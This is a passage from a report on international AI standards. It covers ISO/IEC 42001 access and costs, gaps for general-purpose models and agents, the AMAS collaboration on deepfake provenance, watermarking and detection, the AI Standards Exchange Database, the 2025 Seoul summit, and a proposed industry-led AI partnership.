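European AI standards have faced similar complaints. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission was not doing enough to make the standard-setting process transparent and inclusive. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them, but urged it to press for more open procedures. The decision does not apply to SC 42,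 where a member that objects has to rely on the appeals procedure of ISO and the IEC.

### What the texts cost

Readers normally have to buy ISO and IEC standards. The Irish edition of ISO/IEC 42001 costs €82 before tax for 51 pages, according to NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), while the German edition costs at least €161.20. These prices are small compared with the cost of an audit, but they are a greater obstacle for a patients' group or a student who wants to know what a certified hospital has promised, especially as one standard often refers to others that are also for sale.

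Standards bodies use sales income to support their work, so free access would require other funding. SC 42 showed some willingness to make exceptions in April 2023, when it supported a request to make the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, freely available. The case for free access is stronger for standards with legal effects. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning could apply to EN 18286, but it is much harder to extend to ISO/IEC 42001, which the EU has not cited.

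### General-purpose models and agents

SC 42 started work on ISO/IEC 42001 two years before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre found that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including generative AI.

The committee's main defence is that a management standard does not depend on a particular technology. The hospital could apply the same clauses to a chatbot or an agent as to its triage model. This is true, but the standard leaves the hardest technical questions to the organisation using it. The 38 controls do not specify what permissions an agent should have, or how to test a general-purpose model that people can use for thousands of tasks.

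SC 42 has begun to fill the gap. By September 2024 it was working on amendments to cover generative AI and had added human oversight and the labelling of AI to its programme. BSI's June 2026 list also includes a draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, and a draft report on people and machines working as a team. The specification will offer guidance, so it will not give auditors new requirements to check.

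Europe's standards have a similar weakness. The Commission left the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models out of its request for standards and has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for them instead. According to Nannini and colleagues, neither the act nor the European drafts of January 2026 use "agent" as a category. They regard this as deliberate, because the act's definition of an AI system already includes agents and will not become outdated when designs change.

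But their analysis also shows that general rules are difficult to apply to agents whose behaviour may change as they gather experience. A provider that cannot trace those changes cannot show that the product still matches the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents whose changes cannot be traced cannot currently meet the act's requirements. An annual audit of a company's procedures is a weak safeguard for such agents unless the company also monitors what they do between audits.

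## Joint work on deepfakes, a shared database and the AI standards summit

Several standards committees are working separately on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound created or altered with AI. An ISO committee on document management is drafting a standard for recording a file's history. The JPEG group, part of an ISO/IEC committee on media coding, has a standard on trust in images. ITU has projects on watermarks and on services that check video, and SC 42 is working on the labelling of AI. Without coordination, a camera maker or a social network could face several incompatible ways of doing the same job.

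ISO, the IEC and ITU coordinate such work through the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership they set up in 2001. It can bring experts together, publish surveys and suggest who should do what, but it does not approve standards. Any new standard has to go through the ballots of ISO and the IEC or one of ITU's approval processes.

### The forum on deepfakes

ITU held a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking on 31 May 2024, during its AI for Good summit. According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the workshop led to a decision to set up a permanent forum under the World Standards Cooperation, called the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS).

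ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* give AMAS four aims: to provide a place for discussion, map existing standards, identify gaps and support government policy. AMAS works by consensus. Its management consists of ITU, ISO, the IEC, the JPEG group, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a specification for recording a file's history. ITU provided the secretariat for the first year, after which the task rotates among the three Geneva organisations.

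The terms of reference open participation to standards bodies and industry consortia, but the membership is broader and includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the companies DataTrails and Deep Media, and Witness, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights.

The chair, Alessandra Sala, works for the image library Shutterstock. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi head the technical work. Adobe helped found C2PA and Ebrahimi leads the JPEG group, so the people in charge of mapping the standards have a stake in two of the main ones. They also know the subject unusually well, and ITU's health group made a similar trade-off when it let companies edit documents on testing their own kind of product.

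### One altered photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and a news agency publishes it. Someone then uses an AI tool to add soldiers and posts the result on a social network, claiming that the army has seized the town. Provenance data, a watermark and a detector could each help a reader of the post in a different way.

Provenance data begins in the camera, which calculates a "hash", a short code that changes if the image data changes. The camera signs the hash with a secret key, along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public certificate. When the agency crops the picture, its software adds a signed entry with a new hash. If the AI tool supports the system, it adds an entry too, and the reader can see that someone edited the picture with AI. If the tool alters the picture but leaves the old record in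 place, the hash no longer matches, so the reader can tell that the picture has changed since the agency signed it, but not how it changed.

The easiest way to defeat this is to remove the record. A screenshot does not copy it, and a platform may delete it during upload. The altered picture then looks like the millions of genuine photographs that never had a record. A valid signature shows who vouched for a file but does not prove that the picture is genuine, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake.

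A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. If an AI tool adds one, anyone with the right software can find out that the tool produced or edited the picture. The watermark may not show whether the tool added soldiers or merely removed a speck of dust. Someone making a fake can choose a tool that adds no watermark, or damage the pattern by running the picture through another AI model. Someone could also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

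A detector looks for statistical traces of AI and gives a score. It works even if the camera or AI tool added no identifying information to the picture, but it can miss the output of newer tools, and compression can hide the traces. False alarms are a problem even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose the agency checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of which were altered with AI. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the altered pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag 90 altered pictures and 495 genuine ones. About 85 per cent of the flagged pictures would be genuine.

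The methods can support one another. For example, a watermark can point to a copy of the provenance record stored elsewhere, so that a reader who has only a screenshot can still find the record. But a watermark or a detector would not help against someone who posts an unaltered photograph and claims it shows a different town. Provenance data would help only if the record survived and included the location.

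### What the technical paper maps

AMAS published two papers in July 2025. The technical paper sorts existing standards and specifications into five clusters.

| Cluster | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Where a file came from and how it changed | C2PA's Content Credentials; ISO 22144 |
| Trust and authenticity | Ways to judge whether media is genuine | JPEG Trust; ITU's criteria for services that check video |
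| Asset identifiers | Unique codes for files | International Standard Content Code |
| Rights declarations | Ownership, permitted uses and opting out of AI training | Robots.txt, a file of instructions for programs that crawl websites |
| Watermarking | Marks that show origin, ownership or the use of AI | ITU's watermarking guidelines |

The Japanese Standards Association's bilingual edition of the *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* has 34 numbered entries, while ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* gives the total as "over 35". About half come under trust and authenticity, and some appear in several clusters. Besides finished standards, the list includes drafts, an SC 42 technical report that contains no requirements, and a review of watermarking for medical images.

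The paper was meant to identify gaps, but it does not list specific missing standards or propose which organisation should write them. It calls more generally for work to reconcile overlapping standards and make systems compatible, and mentions new watermarking techniques and decentralised storage of provenance records as promising.

The terms of reference list deepfake detection, watermarking and provenance as subjects to map, but the map has no cluster for detection. The only entry with "detection" in its title is ITU's set of criteria for video-checking services. A bank comparing tools for spotting cloned voices would find little help there.

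Progress on the provenance standards was uneven when the paper came out. C2PA had already published its specification, while ISO 22144, which also covers Content Credentials, was still in progress. JPEG Trust was further along, at least in part:

- **Part 1**, the basic framework, appeared in 2025, and a second edition was already in progress.
- **Part 2**, a catalogue of ready-made "trust profiles", was in progress.
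- **Part 3**, on watermarking, had only just started.

A trust profile sets out what a user needs to know before relying on a picture. A news agency's profile might require a camera signature and reject any AI editing, while an advertising firm's might accept AI editing if the record discloses it. JPEG Trust therefore does not need a single definition of a trustworthy image, but two users can reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

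### What the policy paper asks of governments

The other paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*, is for policymakers and regulators. Buttle and Parokkil (2025) recommend that governments plan for prevention, detection and response, with a separate plan for each kind of event. Before an election, for example, an electoral office might digitally sign its official videos, watch for fake voting instructions and decide in advance how to correct them.

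They also ask governments to take part in standards work, use international standards in controlled trials of new technologies and rules, and consider privacy and bias. Governments could ask companies to adopt digital signatures and secure timestamps. The most demanding proposal is a scheme to test and certify tools that authenticate media. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this could give buyers evidence of how well a product works.

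Most of the recommendations ask governments only to "consider" or "support" something. Buttle and Parokkil provide checklists and a matrix of regulatory options, but leave each government to decide whether to make its rules compulsory and what penalties to set. That is probably unavoidable in a paper for countries with very different laws on speech. The secretariats of ISO, the IEC and ITU prepared both papers, and neither went through formal approval, so they do not bind the organisations' members.

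AMAS released two more papers in 2026. One compares how different regions' laws deal with generative AI, and the other updates the technical paper, according to Sala's *Building trust in AI-generated media*. Sala also argues that laws on deepfakes should include media literacy, because technology alone will not protect people.

Sala's *From deepfakes to digital trust* describes AMITO, a tool produced by a programme for young researchers. People can forward a suspicious image or video to it on WhatsApp or Telegram. It examines provenance data, signs of manipulation and publicly available evidence, then explains what it found and how uncertain the result is. For the picture of the flooded street, it might find the agency's original, which would be more convincing than a detector's score. The researchers have also built a map of national rules on AI-generated content, which they hope to develop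 into a machine-readable "compliance passport" that would travel with a file and use C2PA's specification.

### The shared database

The AI Standards Exchange Database opened in July 2025 and covers AI standards in general. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes it as a single point of access to over 700 standards and technical reports. ITU, ISO and the IEC built it with partners including the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. ITU's *AI for Good Member States briefing 2026* lists two further components, a news and networking service and standards-based training, which was due in 2026.

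The database is useful because no one organisation's catalogue covers the whole field. A hospital looking for guidance on its triage model might otherwise search only ISO's website and miss a relevant document from ITU or the IEEE. A listing shows that a document exists and who produced it, but not whether other hospitals use it, whether it works or whether it satisfies a legal duty. Since the database includes technical reports, the hospital also has to check whether a document contains any requirements.

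For the same reason, the size of the collection is a poor measure of progress. If two organisations publish competing specifications for the same task, the collection grows by two entries, even though users might be better off with one.

### The Seoul summit

ISO, the IEC and ITU announced a joint AI standards summit in October 2024, shortly after United Nations members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit*, Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU-T's secretariat, calls an event in New Delhi that month the "first edition". The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted the much larger meeting in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that over 300 people from 65 countries attended.

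The three organisations issued the Seoul Statement there, with four commitments:

1. To build "socio-technical dimensions" into the development of standards.
2. To deepen understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other.
3. To strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards.
4. To increase cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI skills and training.

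ISO announced the statement at nine o'clock on the first morning, so the discussions at the summit can hardly have shaped it.

"Socio-technical" means looking at a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. The British industry association techUK, which attended, explained the commitment as making standards reflect how people develop, use and experience AI in practice. Engineers on a committee drafting a provenance standard would normally ask whether software can still verify the signature after the agency crops the flood photograph. Under the Seoul commitments, they should also ask how the standard would affect the photographer.

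A record with a photographer's name and location could put her in danger if she works under a repressive government. If social networks give less prominence to pictures without a record, people with cheap phones may find it harder to publicise abuses. The committee could make the name optional, let users remove the location without invalidating the rest of the record, and tell software makers not to present a missing record as a sign of forgery. It would need to consult groups such as Witness and run trials with ordinary users to make these choices well.

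There are good reasons to doubt that much will change. On human rights, the organisations committed only to better understanding, which they could achieve with a few workshops. ISO's announcement included no deadlines, budget or date for another summit. Engineers also have no special authority to decide how to balance privacy against the public's interest in knowing where a picture came from, and many people would rather leave that to legislatures and courts. But a committee that makes the name compulsory for purely technical reasons has still made a decision about privacy.

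Human rights groups took part in the Seoul summit. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) welcomed the role that standards could play in rights-based AI governance. In the year since, AMAS's comparison of national laws has been a modest step towards linking standards with public policy. However, consumer and civil society groups still have no vote in ISO or the IEC.

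### A possible industry-led alternative

According to TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026), published on 2 November, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) signed a letter of intent in Seoul. They will study whether to create an industry-led "AI Partnership Project".

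The model is 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Companies join 3GPP through a regional standards body and send engineers to shared working groups. The regional bodies then publish the results as their own standards, so a phone bought in Seoul works in Paris. All three signatories already belong to 3GPP. ETSI and TTA also have an agreement, renewed in March 2025, that lets each adopt the other's documents (ETSI, 2025).

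The plan is at a very early stage. The three bodies have not created an organisation, chosen which technologies to cover or set a date for a decision. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, said that regions sometimes have different priorities for AI standards, and that the cooperation could complement existing work by focusing on practical needs.

Even so, the letter suggests that these bodies see a need the Geneva organisations are not fully meeting. Companies have no seat of their own in SC 42, and ITU's member states have been arguing over how far its AI work should go. An industry-led group could avoid both problems and might work faster, especially on technical matters such as how AI systems from different suppliers exchange data. It would be less suited to questions like the photographer's safety, where companies are only one of the interested parties.

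In November 2026, ITU also signed a letter of intent with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, on open AI for telecommunications. De Looper (2026) reports in *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* that the letter is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet.

The new partnership would not necessarily compete with the Geneva bodies. In mobile technology, ITU sets the requirements for each generation, 3GPP writes detailed specifications, and ITU then recognises those that meet the requirements. In AI, companies could similarly draft the specifications, and ITU, ISO or the IEC could give them wider international standing. But 3GPP also includes American, Chinese and Indian standards bodies, and none of them signed the letter. Without the United States and China, the partnership would lack the countries where most leading AI developers are based. Both countries already take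 part in ITU and SC 42.
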